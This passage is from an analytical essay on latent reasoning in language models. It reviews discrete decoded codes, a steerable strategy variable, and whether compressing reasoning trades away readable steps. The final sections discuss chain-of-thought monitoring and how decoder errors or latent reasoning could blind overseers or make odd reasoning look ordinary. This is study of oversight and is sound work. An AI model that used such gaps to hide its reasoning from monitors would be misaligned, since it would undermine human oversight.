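These numbers don't isolate the effect of discreteness. The CoLaR results come from earlier papers, and CoLaR's vectors aren't derived from images of text. Reinforcement learning accounts for 14.8 points of the 22.2-point gap between the codes and CoLaR on GSM8K-Aug. The baseline with written steps had only supervised training, so the comparison may understate its advantage over the codes.

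### What the decoded steps show

Chang and colleagues describe the codes as interpretable because the decoder can turn them into text. In their first example, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The decoded reasoning multiplies 3 by 60 to get "180 miles in a sprint", then by 3 to get 540 miles. The model's answer, 540, is correct, but the unit in the decoded text should be metres.

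The arithmetic in this trace is right, but the trace gives 180 as the number of miles in a sprint, when it is the number of metres James runs in a session. Chang and colleagues consider such slips inconsequential. They think the codes keep the mathematical structure and drop names and units, which the decoder has to fill in. That would explain this example. But the decoder may also be guessing more than the units, because it has learned from a million solutions what usually comes next, and 3 × 60 = 180 is easy to predict. A reader can't tell from the text which parts came from the codes.

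Another example from the paper is harder to dismiss. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which he sells for $1.50 each, and it costs $3 a year to look after. The question is how many years pass before he makes money. The model correctly answers 1, but the decoded reasoning multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, and then multiplies that by 12. This calculation is wrong and doesn't lead to 1.

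Chang and colleagues describe this as noise in reconstructing large numbers. They also write that the decoded chains contain the correct operations across all the benchmarks, but this chain does not. Either the decoder decoded the codes incorrectly or the model reached the answer without them, perhaps because the huge harvest makes "1" an easy guess.

The codes are an exact record of what the model generated, so the decoder works from better evidence than the backward model in CSI:Summarization, which receives only the finished text. But the decoder still infers the words shown on screen. During reinforcement learning, the language model changes while the decoder and codebook stay fixed, so the model could start using a code in a way the decoder was not trained on.

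The process reward discourages such drift only indirectly. It requires another model to answer correctly when given the question and the decoded text, but that model may solve an easy problem even if the trace is faulty. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations by how much they help people also applies here.

To show that the codes affect the answer, researchers need to change them. The closest experiment in the paper's appendices limits a related four-billion-parameter model to at most four codes, which lowers its average accuracy over four benchmarks from 63.2% to 50.8%. The later codes therefore improve accuracy, but even tokens without content can help a model by giving it more steps of computation. Hao and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding meaningless "pause" tokens improved results on a variety of tasks. Replacing one code with another would test what the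 codes mean, but Chang and colleagues never do this.

Their system already has the parts for such a test. Someone could edit James's solution to say 4 × 60 = 240 and 240 × 3 = 720. The program would render this text as an image, convert it to codes and have the model answer from those. An answer of 720 would be good evidence that the codes carry the calculation, while 540 would suggest that the model worked it out from the question or corrected the error. The same procedure would let users set the reasoning by writing ordinary text, much as GenNI users get a state sequence by typing a sentence.

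Chang was also the first author of *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which calls continuous vectors steerable, moves them, and measures the effect on reasoning. The equivalent experiment is missing for the discrete codes, which are supposedly more controllable.

### Setting the strategy

Unlike these codes, Altabaa and Lafferty's $z$ was trained to stand for a whole strategy, such as adding in pairs. Their generator receives the router's choice as an extra token, and weighting the training towards surprising tokens gets the generator to use that choice.

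Their theoretical analysis shows why the standard objective doesn't do this by itself. With a weight $\beta$ on the penalty for information in $z$, the average loss is

$$H(Y|X) - (1-\beta)\, I(Y;Z|X) + \text{fitting errors}.$$

(The full version adds a term for the complexity of the router and generator.) The first term is the uncertainty about the solution given the problem, which training can't change. The second contains the information that $z$ carries about the solution. The standard objective has $\beta = 1$, so the second term vanishes and the objective doesn't favour an informative $z$ over a useless one. A choice among three equally likely strategies carries $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, encoding that choice perfectly in $z$ lowers the loss by 0.99 nats.

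However, a low $\beta$ rewards any information, including details of wording. In one set of experiments, Altabaa and Lafferty tried three values of $\beta$. Standard training gave weak results at all three, while their own objectives worked once $\beta$ was low enough. When they reversed the weighting to emphasise predictable tokens, $z$ matched the strategies less well. This supports their explanation that a solution's strategy is set at the surprising tokens.

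Each of their six kinds of task has three possible strategies:

| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| add four numbers | left to right, right to left, in pairs |
| sort five numbers | bubble sort, insertion sort, merge sort |
| find a path through a grid | right first, down first, alternating |
| solve an equation such as 3x + 6 = 21 | subtract then divide, divide then subtract, inverse operations |
| convert a number to another base | repeated division, via binary, decomposition |
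| add two three-digit numbers | right to left with carrying, left to right in parts, by rounding |

A program can label each solution's strategy, but the model never receives these labels during training. To test whether a value of $z$ leads to the same strategy on different problems, the researchers draw a value, generate a solution to one problem, and reuse the value on another problem of the same kind. If a value made the model add 3, 7, 2, 8 in pairs, it should also make the model add 5, 1, 4, 6 in pairs, with the steps 5 + 1 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10 and 6 + 10 = 16. If $z$ had no effect on the strategy and three strategies were equally likely, the two solutions would use the same one a third of the time.

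This test is stricter than checking whether different values of $z$ give different strategies for one problem. Altabaa and Lafferty tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which they had first trained on the tasks. Both their objective and standard training produced valid solutions, but strategies carried over to new problems with their objective and did not do so reliably with standard training.

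However, their two main scores, the share of solutions that are valid and how often the strategy matches on a second problem, don't establish that $z$ controls the strategy. A model that ignored $z$ and always added from left to right would get full marks on both. The researchers' plots make this unlikely here, since they show the values of $z$ separating by strategy during training. A score for how many of the three strategies a user can obtain would test this directly.

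Since this $z$ is a continuous vector of 64 numbers, steering a strategy doesn't require a discrete variable. It may not require named strategies either. A user could supply a worked solution, have the inference network estimate its $z$, and apply that value to a new problem to request the same approach. A menu of strategies would require a finite list, which developers could build by grouping the values of $z$ and naming the groups. They would need separate names for each kind of task, because a region's meaning depends on the task.

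In these experiments, the researchers set $z$ themselves. Altabaa and Lafferty suggest that the method could eventually help models explore neglected strategies during reinforcement learning, or let operators permit some kinds of reasoning and exclude others.

### Shorter reasoning or readable steps

On GSM8K-Aug, Discrete Latent Reasoning shortens the reasoning to about an eighteenth of its written length, which saves time and compute but lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points. Better training may narrow that gap, so accuracy alone is not enough reason to prefer written steps.

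Written steps also allow oversight, because people or other programs can check a model's reasoning for mistakes and signs of unwanted behaviour before acting on its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, calls this "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in its subtitle. The opportunity could disappear if developers switch to latent reasoning, which they might do just to save computation.

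Even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal a problem, and an overseer can test a suspicious step by editing it. With continuous vectors, the overseer first has to build a tool that can read them. Written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though, so a harmless-looking chain doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. Sceptics can also argue that, for this reason, losing the written steps might matter less than it seems.

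A decoder such as Chang and colleagues' is one such tool, but its errors complicate oversight. If the decoded text has "miles" where the question has "metres", the overseer can't tell whether the model or the decoder made the mistake. This hardly matters in a school problem, but in a dosage calculation the unit may be what the overseer needs to check. An overseer who gets used to dismissing odd passages as decoder noise may also dismiss a real warning. Because the decoder learned from ordinary maths solutions, it might also turn unusual reasoning into an ordinary-looking solution.

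A model could also write some steps in words and compress the rest. Coconut and *Token Assorted* both compress the beginning of a solution first. This is often a poor choice for oversight, because a model tends to choose its strategy in the early steps, and much of what follows is routine. A system designed for inspection would write out the choice of method and compress the arithmetic, which a calculator can check.
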